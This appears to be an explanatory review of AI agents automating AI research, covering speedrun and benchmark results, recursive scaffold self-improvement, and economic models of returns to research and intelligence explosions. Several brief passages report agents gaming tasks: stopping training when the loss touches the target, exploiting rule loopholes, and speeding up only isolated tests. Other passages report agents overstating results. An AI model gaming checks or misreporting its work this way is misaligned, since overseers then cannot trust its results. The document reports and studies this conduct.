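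Making progress is harder when starting from the human record. In July 2026, researchers tested this on the ordinary, timed version of the speedrun. They introduced a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

The researchers first estimated the cost of human progress. Two leading contestants recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together made training about 10% faster. Combining this with a wider estimate for the whole competition, the researchers arrived at about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. They then gave six models budgets of up to $10,000 each, starting from a record set in March 2026. Most of the money was spent on running experiments.

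Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real improvement of about 1.5%, with an expenditure horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%, with an expenditure horizon of $2,300. At the estimated rate, people would have achieved about 4% with the full $10,000. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when the researchers repeated the measurements.

The dollar figures are very uncertain. If a 1% improvement costs people only $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The kind of improvement the agents found is clearer. The competition's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best agents' ideas, but thought most of them only adjusted settings and would be of little use for other models. One of the best ideas was a faster way to load data, which makes better use of hardware but doesn't improve learning.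 Some of the others were closer to cheating, such as stopping training as soon as the loss touched the target.

### Why agents start fast and then stall

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain this pattern by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent is like a cheap robot that picks quickly but can't reach the higher branches. A person picks slowly but can reach them all. The share of apples left on the tree is

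λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick. The second covers the high apples, where spending on agents has no effect.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI agent can find a fifth of the possible algorithmic improvements, and finds those ten times as fast as a person with the same budget.

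| Amount spent | Apples picked by a person alone | Apples picked by an agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 20% |
| 1 | 63% | 20% |

The agent is ahead at first, but it falls behind people just before spending reaches 0.2, which is its expenditure horizon, and then levels off at 20%. A company that can use both should switch to people even earlier, when spending on the agent reaches about 0.08, because from then on a person finds more apples with the next dollar than the agent does.

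In this model, a company also can't double its progress by running the same agent twice, because the first run has already made the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could match between a week and a month of a professional's work on a well-studied problem, but two such agents would not achieve as much as two professionals. A more capable agent can find harder improvements, so progress jumps when a new AI model comes out and then slows again.

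In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to the training code of a small language model over two days. About 20 of them helped, together cutting training time by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but did not consider them groundbreaking. They included new values for the optimizer's constants and even a change of random seed. Chi and colleagues cite a comparison in which conventional programs for tuning settings beat an agent at this kind of work.

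Newer models seem to make more original improvements. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a competition to train a small image classifier quickly. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained most of their speed by shortening the training schedule, while Claude Fable introduced new ideas. Fable was also good at exploiting loopholes in the rules.

The weakness of the apple-picking model is that it treats the agent's reach as fixed and every apple as separate. It doesn't account for Fable 5's repeated gains in the step-counting speedrun, which came partly from retrying old ideas after other changes had made them useful. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that human discoveries may also bring new apples within an agent's reach.

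### Reinventing a method

The largest algorithmic gains came from ideas like attention, which nobody could have found by adjusting the settings of an older method. Testing whether an agent can invent something valuable requires a method that works but that the agent has never seen.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test, which Epoch AI calls InnovationEval. The agents had to find a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which human researchers had published after the models' training data ended. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each attempt a single score, which doesn't show where a failed attempt went wrong. In SDPO, the model processes its attempt again together with feedback, such as an error message. The feedback improves the model's token predictions, and training moves the predictions it makes without feedback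 towards these.

The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew about SDPO, so their results are little evidence of whether models can invent such methods.

Fable 5 did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the speedrun but worse on this task. Chance could easily explain the reversal, since there was only one method to reinvent, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating success in speedruns as a measure of general research ability.

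The test also puts the agents at a disadvantage by comparing them with a human method that worked. Researchers publish their successes, and nobody counts the human teams that looked for a better way to do reinforcement learning and found nothing. A fair comparison would give human researchers the same problem, budget and time without telling them about SDPO. Without such a comparison, the result shows only that these agents could not match one successful human idea on demand, not that they are worse than a typical researcher.

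### Open-ended research

In both the speedrun and InnovationEval, the agent knows what it has to improve. Researchers often have to decide for themselves what to improve, what evidence would settle the question, and when to give up on an approach. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested these abilities using two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent received each paper's central question and had to write its own paper. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

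The agent used Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 for running the model, additional credits for experiments, and internet access. It completed all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found its choice of data and experiments unprincipled and judged that its conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

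The agents' first ideas were often sensible and resembled the human authors' ideas. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, found no effect, and presented this as a substantial finding. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They also left more than half of the money for running the model unspent, although they could see how much remained and had instructions to use it.

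Perhaps the agents' most revealing failure was how they handled criticism. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. Many of the reviewers' objections matched those the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats when they needed to run new experiments.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues thought a poor scaffold might have caused the failures, so they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. Almost all the same failures occurred. The questions were about AI research in general, so the results are only indirect evidence about learning algorithms. But an agent that can't tell when an approach has failed would also have trouble finding a new algorithm, unless it could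 use a benchmark score to detect the failure.

### An agent that rewrites research agents

All these experiments use an agent to improve other software. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an agent improve a research agent. Their system, AIDE² from the company Weco AI, has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits code to raise a score on tasks such as training a model or solving a scheduling-type puzzle. In the outer loop, a second agent edits the research agent's code. The system grades each new version of the research agent on data that agent can't see, under a fixed budget, and keeps the version only if it beats the best so far.

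The outer agent rewrote only the scaffold. The language models stayed the same, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash in the inner loop and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer one. The original research agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so it tended to keep refining one idea. The rewritten agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious changes and complete rewrites. It favours strategies that have worked but keeps trying the others, and it regularly applies a different strategy to its best solution.

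The other main change was to the agent's memory. The original agent included the full history of its work in its requests to the language model, so the requests became longer and more expensive. Its successor included a short summary instead. This made the requests 7 to 50 times shorter on the benchmarks, which left money for more experiments.

In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven became the new best version. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Picking the highest of many noisy grades tends to exaggerate progress, so the researchers also tested the new agents on four benchmarks not used in the selection. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the original set. An earlier version scored higher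 than the final agent on two of them.

The new agents also cheated less when the task was to write faster programs for AI chips. The share of programs that sped up the isolated test but not real training fell from 55% with the original agent to 32%, although the grade had not rewarded this improvement.

This is good evidence that an AI system can improve a scaffold for AI research, but it does not yet show that the improved agent is better at making improvements. Throughout the main run, the engineers' agent produced each new version by rewriting the previous one, and none of the new versions were used to do the rewriting.

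Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in an "ignition test". They put one of the improved agents in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the engineers' agent. Each had three runs of 50 steps and started from the same research agent. The improved agent reached an average grade of 0.780, and the engineers' agent 0.782. The improved agent came close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while the engineers' agent took about 40. This difference would be important if it were real, but the researchers consider the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs and the runs varied widely. More runs would have been too expensive.

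### Results at each level

Some of the clearest practical gains are in the use of hardware. AlphaEvolve, which Google introduced in 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tests the new versions automatically, and bases further proposals on the best ones. According to Cunningham and Shetty, it made an important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster and found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. That capacity amounts to a lot of computers, but these gains are small for a self-improvement loop. If the faster operation had taken up a tenth of the training time, for example, the whole run would have been only about 2% shorter.

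AI companies also use agents to carry out existing training methods. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol did the post-training from a fairly vague instruction. Kirgis and colleagues more cautiously describe OpenAI as claiming that Sol helped with the work and saved researchers several weeks. They note that this claim does not appear in the 81-page document on the model's abilities and risks. Under either account, running a post-training procedure well doesn't show that Sol can invent a better one.

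| What agents improved | Strongest result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Use of hardware | AlphaEvolve made an operation in Gemini's training 23% faster | A chip has a maximum speed |
| Scaffold | AIDE² produced an agent that matched or beat the engineers' agent on four new benchmarks | The language model inside it stayed the same |
| Training data | Agents in AI4AI-Bench generated solved Sokoban puzzles and trained a perfect player | A program could supply the right moves |
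| Learning algorithm, with familiar ideas | Fable 5 cut the steps in a speedrun by 17% | The trained model is tiny, and the human record is still better |
| Learning algorithm, with a new idea | GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from SDPO | Only one method, and no human comparison |
| The ability to improve AI | An agent from AIDE² did about as well as the engineers' agent at rewriting other agents | Too few runs to show an advantage |

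These results will probably be out of date soon. AI4AI-Bench, the speedruns and the tests with unpublished papers all used models older than GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. In the step-counting speedrun, GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%, so one new release can make a large difference where progress is easy to score.

It is less clear whether the newest models have overcome the problems with open-ended work. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported on a benchmark of 25 machine-learning research problems. Agents have 12 hours and must design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell short of the benchmark's target. In the same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), based on METR's tests of public models, that the abilities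 needed for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

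## When improvement feeds on itself: the return to research

AI agents can get steadily better at research without making AI progress accelerate, because the remaining improvements get harder to find. To compare the two effects, most researchers start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The equation can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant during the twentieth century even though the number of researchers grew exponentially.

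### The Jones equation

An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when one of its inputs rises by 1%. If 1% more researchers make 0.6% more progress in a year, the elasticity is 0.6. If the elasticity is constant, it appears as an exponent in the formula, so doubling the number of researchers here multiplies progress by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

For AI research, the Jones equation is

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

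Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and L is the amount of research labour. (The full version also has a constant that sets the units.) The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1, because people who work on a problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

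growth rate = L^λ × A^(−β)

With a fixed research staff, growth slows as A rises. If β is 0.5, for example, the growth rate halves each time efficiency quadruples. Steady growth requires a growing staff, and the rise in L^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(−β) exactly:

λ × (growth rate of L) = β × (growth rate of A)

The ratio of the two growth rates is the return to research:

return = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of L) = λ / β

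With a return of 1, efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles, but with a return of 0.5, it doubles only each time effort quadruples.

### When AI systems do the research

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling efficiency doubles their number, research labour is L = K × A, where K is the compute for running them. Putting this into the Jones equation gives

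dA/dt = K^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate = K^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if the return to research is above 1. Each gain in efficiency then adds research labour faster than ideas get harder to find, so progress accelerates even without growth in outside inputs. The amount of compute affects the speed of progress, but not whether it accelerates.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses r for the return λ/β, while Ord uses it for the whole exponent 1+λ−β, which causes confusion. Both equal 1 when λ = β, so they give the same threshold for accelerating progress, but their values can differ otherwise. If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, for instance, the return is 2 and the exponent is 1.5.

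In the simplest case, with λ = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/return − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the next four take the following times.

| Return to research | Work for each doubling, compared with the previous one | Days taken by the first five doublings | Course of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times as much | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | slows down |
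| 1 | 2 times as much | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | steady exponential growth |
| 1.4 | 1.6 times as much | 30, 25, 20, 17, 14 | speeds up |

Even a return of 0.7 raises efficiency 32-fold in about ten months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this case to show that a loop could "fizzle" and still produce about a year of progress at roughly today's overall pace, at a time when AI systems would already be very capable.

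The return determines whether progress speeds up, but λ also affects how sharply. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts λ, the elasticity of progress with respect to AI labour, at 0.3, because research also needs compute for experiments. With a return of 1.4, each doubling then takes 94% as long as the last, and after ten doublings progress is 1.8 times as fast as at the start. With the same return and a λ of 1, it would be about 7 times as fast.

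### What the simple model leaves out

Ord points out that this models an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. He considers it something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on increasing their own intelligence.

The measurements also don't match the model. A company can run more AI researchers on the same chips only if each one takes less compute to run, but most measurements of algorithmic efficiency are about training.

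A further assumption is that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to test one change before they can plan the next. AI research also has steps that must be done in order, and a million AI researchers would need to avoid repeating each other's work.

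How many researchers can usefully work at once depends on tools such as software for coordinating teams of agents. If these tools improve at least as fast as research labour grows, the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion may take longer or never happen. A historical return below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but a return above 1 no longer guarantees one. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period to see when extra agents stop helping.

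### Estimates of the return

The simplest estimate of the return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil and colleagues illustrate this with the American economy, where productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 and research effort grew by 5.15%, which gives a return of about 0.27. Their more elaborate statistical fit gives about 0.25.

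Returns for software seem to be much higher. Erdil and colleagues converted the chess program Stockfish's gains in playing strength into savings in computation, counting about 99 Elo points as one doubling of efficiency. They also studied several other kinds of software, and Forethought lists the central estimates.

| Field | Return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best solution under simple constraints) | 1.1 |
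| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Programs that test whether a logical formula can be true | 3.5 |

Forethought relies most on the estimate for image recognition, the field closest to current AI. But the 90% interval for that estimate runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so even the best evidence does not show whether the return is above 1.

Much of the uncertainty is about what to count as research effort. For Stockfish, one could count the people who work on leading chess programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. The narrower group may have grown much faster from a small start, which would lower the estimated return. If efficiency triples every year, the return is 1.6 if research effort doubles every year, but 0.8 if it quadruples.

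Inputs can also come from unexpected places. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who collected the American data, also wanted to study the falling price of light. They gave up because the price depended on research into electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not tell how much of that research to include.

A long record doesn't necessarily make the two parameters easier to estimate separately. In the American data, productivity and research effort rise together so closely that 66 yearly observations contain about as much information on the separate values of λ and β as three independent ones. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the possibility that λ is zero, meaning that this measure of research effort has no effect on productivity. The data give a fairly precise estimate of the return if one assumes, on other grounds, that research does have an effect.

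The software estimates are also less reliable for predicting a loop on fixed chips because they come from a period when computers were improving quickly. Researchers could run more experiments every year and try methods that had not worked at smaller scale. Forethought first puts the return for AI software at 1 to 4, then lowers it to 0.5 to 2 for a fixed amount of hardware.

Forethought's later paper sets out the adjustments one by one.

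| Consideration | Estimated return |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also makes more capable models possible | 2.8 |
| Post-training and scaffolds improve too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers cannot move on to larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that the return is above 1 when AI systems take over the research. This is a useful way to lay out the reasoning, but the steps are mostly judgements. The step that raises the estimate most assumes that using a doubling of training efficiency to build a better model is worth two doublings in the number of AI researchers. Forethought bases this on estimates of 1.7 doublings from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Without this step, the estimate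 would be about 0.9 even before the last deduction.

The adjustment for larger hardware is also doubtful. It assumes that growth in hardware explains the whole gap between the nine-month and 16-month doubling times that two studies found for image recognition, but the studies differ in other ways too.

### Adding capability to the condition

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to convert better AI into a number of identical researchers. They treat research effort as a combination of human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

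return to research × (elasticity of research effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to efficiency) > 1

The last two factors together give the elasticity of research effort to algorithmic efficiency. In the simpler model this elasticity is 1, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, leaving only the return to research. Here it could be lower, for example if people still do much of the work, or higher if the AI researchers' capability matters more than their number.

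Cunningham and colleagues then estimate as much of the condition as they can:

- **Return to research: 1.** They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year. Staff at leading AI companies grew 2- to 3-fold a year, and the total stock of chips grew 3.3-fold.
- **Elasticity of capability to efficiency: 6.5.** This comes from comparing models' training compute with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and a tenfold gain adds about 15.
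- **Elasticity of research effort to capability: unknown.** For the product to exceed 1, it must be greater than 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15.

The threshold is therefore about 15% more research effort for each additional ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet the threshold.

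To compare this with experience, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. They assumed AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop falls short of the threshold.

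Staff surveys probably overstate the benefit, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Research also speeds up less than engineering does, because experiments still need compute. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 helped researchers far more than replacing GPT-1 with GPT-2 did. The loop could therefore be closer to the threshold now than it was on average over that period.

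### How firm is the result?

These recalculations are simple arithmetic and do not come from Cunningham and colleagues. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho estimated for training as a whole, while research effort still triples, the return rises from 1 to 2.1. The threshold falls to about 7%, and the observed 9% is now above it. If staff became only twice as productive, however, the observed figure drops to about 4% per point. A factor of two is at the top of the 1.4 to 2 range that METR found in a survey of technical workers.

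| | Efficiency triples every year (threshold 15%) | Efficiency grows tenfold every year (threshold 7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff four times as productive (9% per point) | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
| Staff twice as productive (4% per point) | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |

Progress accelerates by itself in only one of the four cases, the one that combines a fast estimate of software progress with a generous estimate of productivity. In that case, with an elasticity of 6.5, tenfold yearly software progress would add 15 ECI points a year. The top score has been rising by slightly less, 14 points a year, so the case fits only if larger training runs have contributed almost nothing.

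Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the company knows how much of its research budget this represents. If total research effort were growing tenfold a year and efficiency threefold, the return would be about 0.5 and the threshold about 32%.

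The elasticity of 6.5 is uncertain too. It is based on the assumption that better algorithms and more training compute raise capability in the same way, which may be false if many algorithmic improvements depend on scale. The calculation is good evidence against a loop that is already far above the threshold, but it can't exclude one near the threshold. AI companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents.

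### Loops through chips, data and revenue

The condition so far covers one loop, in which better training algorithms produce more capable AI researchers. Better algorithms for running models can strengthen this loop by letting a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this effect is currently weak, because agents in the NanoGPT speedrun soon stopped finding improvements.

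Money creates further loops. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which companies can spend on chips and data. With more chips, they can run more experiments and more AI researchers, which leads to better algorithms. Chips and data also make larger training runs possible, which creates a self-improvement loop even if the algorithms stay the same, because larger runs produce more capable AI.

A loop in which revenue buys training compute and compute raises revenue accelerates by itself if doubling the compute more than doubles the money available to buy more. With the same elasticity of 6.5, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points, so each point would have to raise revenue by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with some exceptions such as Anthropic. With ECI rising 14 points a year, that is roughly 8% per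 point, about half of what the loop would need.

Two loops can accelerate together even if neither could alone, because their strengths add up. If staff became four times as productive, the algorithmic loop would have a strength of about 0.56 and the revenue loop about 0.51, for a total of just over 1. If staff became only twice as productive, the total would be about 0.8. These figures are very rough, partly because revenue would have grown somewhat even without better models. AI companies also fund much of their spending with outside investment, which depends more on investors' expectations than on current revenue.

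*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) provides the general mathematics. Its model divides the economy into sectors whose research helps the others, and adds a loop in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth as long as automation spreads quickly enough.

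Hardware research may give better returns than software research. Forethought cites earlier estimates by Tom Davidson of about 7 for computer hardware in general and 5 for AI chips, although both may be too high. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself. The chance is 65% for a loop in which AI improves chip technology and 80% for one in which it increases chip production. These odds are judgements about whether progress would accelerate, not how soon. Loops through factories take much longer than loops through software.

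### Recursive criticality

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev, arrives at a similar threshold by treating improvements somewhat like infections. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average. For AI, the corresponding number is

R_AI = χ × a / σ

Here, a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of this gain that survives the development process, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if R_AI is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

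In the simple Jones model, χ × a corresponds to λ and σ corresponds to β, so R_AI is the return to research. With partial automation, R_AI plays the same role as Cunningham and colleagues' product of three factors. The paper acknowledges how similar the two conditions are and says they were reached independently.

The fraction χ is a useful addition because an AI system can generate many good ideas without improving its successor much. People may lack the time to review the ideas or the compute to test them. If only half the possible gain reaches the next system, a has to be more than twice σ for the loop to sustain itself. χ can be high without full autonomy. A company whose staff quickly check and use AI-generated improvements may pass on more of the gain than a fully automated system whose work often fails its tests.

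Fast progress is poor evidence that R_AI is above 1, since more researchers or chips can also produce it. And R_AI can rise slightly above 1 without visibly speeding up progress at first. To tell whether it is above 1, one would have to measure across several generations how much each new system helps with research and how much harder the research has become.

The time between generations limits the speed of amplification. However much research a company does, the effect of an improvement can grow at most by a factor of R_AI per generation. With an R_AI of 1.2 and six months between generations, the effect grows by at most 44% a year. R_AI can also fall back below 1 as improvements get harder to find, so a period of acceleration may be temporary.

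Measuring a single company may miss the loop, because AI companies learn from one another through published research, shared software and staff who change employers. Suppose two companies each have an R_AI of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from the other company's. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they could, because their R_AI would be 1.1.

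## What could stop the loop: experiments, human judgement and uneven progress

A loop that crosses the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration can fall back below it if something it needs runs short. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses several possible limits. Experiments need compute, training needs data, some research tasks are hard to automate, and some steps take months however many researchers a company has. Each of these could weaken the link between more capable AI and faster research.

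### When researchers need more experiments

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips to test 100 ideas a month, and nobody can tell whether an idea works without testing it. If the company adds 900 AI researchers, it gets a longer list of ideas but still tests only 100 a month. Researchers and experiment compute are complements in this case. But if researchers can often rule out an idea by studying old results, extra researchers replace some of the tests, so researchers and compute are substitutes.

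Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, companies raise the amount of compute per researcher by σ percent. A common formula for the combined research effort is

research effort = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is experiment compute and L is research labour. Both start at 1 and, for simplicity, have equal weight. The table shows how much research effort rises if labour grows while compute stays fixed.

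| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no maximum |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no maximum |

If σ is below 1, adding AI researchers can increase research effort only up to a limit, though that limit may be high. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a σ of 0.83 to set out the sceptics' case, and finds that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. Such a limit rules out an explosion in the strict sense, but a 30-fold speed-up would still compress decades of progress into a year.

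Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute from 2014 to 2024, giving 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, that suggests the two are substitutes.

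The baseline specification measures research compute in operations and gives a σ of 2.58. The other specification measures how many experiments near the size of a leading training run the compute would allow, since larger models may need larger experiments, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. The same data therefore support either no maximum or the strictest possible one, depending on how compute is measured.

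Both estimates are fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the baseline fell to 0.89, across the dividing line. They also had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

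Later estimates of spending suggest a very different ratio. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), 9.6% of this went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. At OpenAI, the other 90% or so paid for experiments, but also for synthetic data, basic research and models it never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of computing operations is probably smaller than their share of spending.

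Such large budgets suggest that researchers can't easily do without experiments. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, calculated the effect on the loop by putting compute's share of research spending at about two-thirds and assuming a σ of 1. Under these assumptions, adding AI researchers increases only the remaining third of the inputs, so the return to research falls to a third of its usual estimate. Their highest central estimate drops from 1.9 to about 0.6, and all the others are also below 1.

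### Getting more from each experiment

Smaller experiments are one way around the limit. If a training run a thousandth of the usual size gives the same answer, the chips for one large experiment can run a thousand small ones. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To change them, AI systems would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. More efficient algorithms don't remove the limit by themselves either, because a full-sized run on a fixed stock of chips takes as many operations as before, even if it produces a better model.

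AI researchers could also choose their experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight research tasks, with each attempt limited to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The model under test only described experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote and ran the code. Human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt at each task served as the baseline.

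The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as this baseline, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A result that took an expert 40 hours of chip time would take the model about 17. The efficiency of leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Extra thinking may also help. A version of Claude Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking while its experiments ran was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, although the interval includes 1, which would mean no gain.

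This is the best available evidence that judgement can replace some experiment compute, but it comes from small, well-defined tasks. The models' final scores improved much more slowly than their efficiency, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model check 540 of the submitted solutions, and it found none with a truly new component. If the savings come mainly from skipping wasteful tests, they will shrink as fewer wasteful tests remain.

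Agents also don't always make good use of the compute they have. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave agents much faster chips, and the average score an automated reviewer gave the agents' papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents typically stopped improving after about nine hours. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) did find that runs with the same agent and model tended to score higher when they used more of their compute budget (a rank correlation of 0.55), but this may be because agents keep going when their search is going well.

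Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they innovate, which could show whether compute drives innovation. They also want to test whether methods from small training runs work in large ones, though few organisations can afford such tests at the largest scale.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing the human researchers in such a trial with AI agents to save money. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for research agents, already lets experimenters vary an agent's budget while keeping everything else the same. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Experiment compute is the limit on progress if doubling the researchers adds almost nothing and doubling the compute helps about as much as doubling both.

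### One task left at human speed

Now suppose compute is plentiful and the company's 100 researchers are divided equally among ten tasks, from writing code to deciding which projects to pursue. Every project needs all ten tasks. AI takes over nine and does them almost instantly. If all 100 people can do the tenth task equally well, the other 90 move to it and the company completes ten times as many projects. After that, improving the AI's work on the nine tasks does not raise output further. If those 90 people have no talent for the tenth task, output does not rise even at first.

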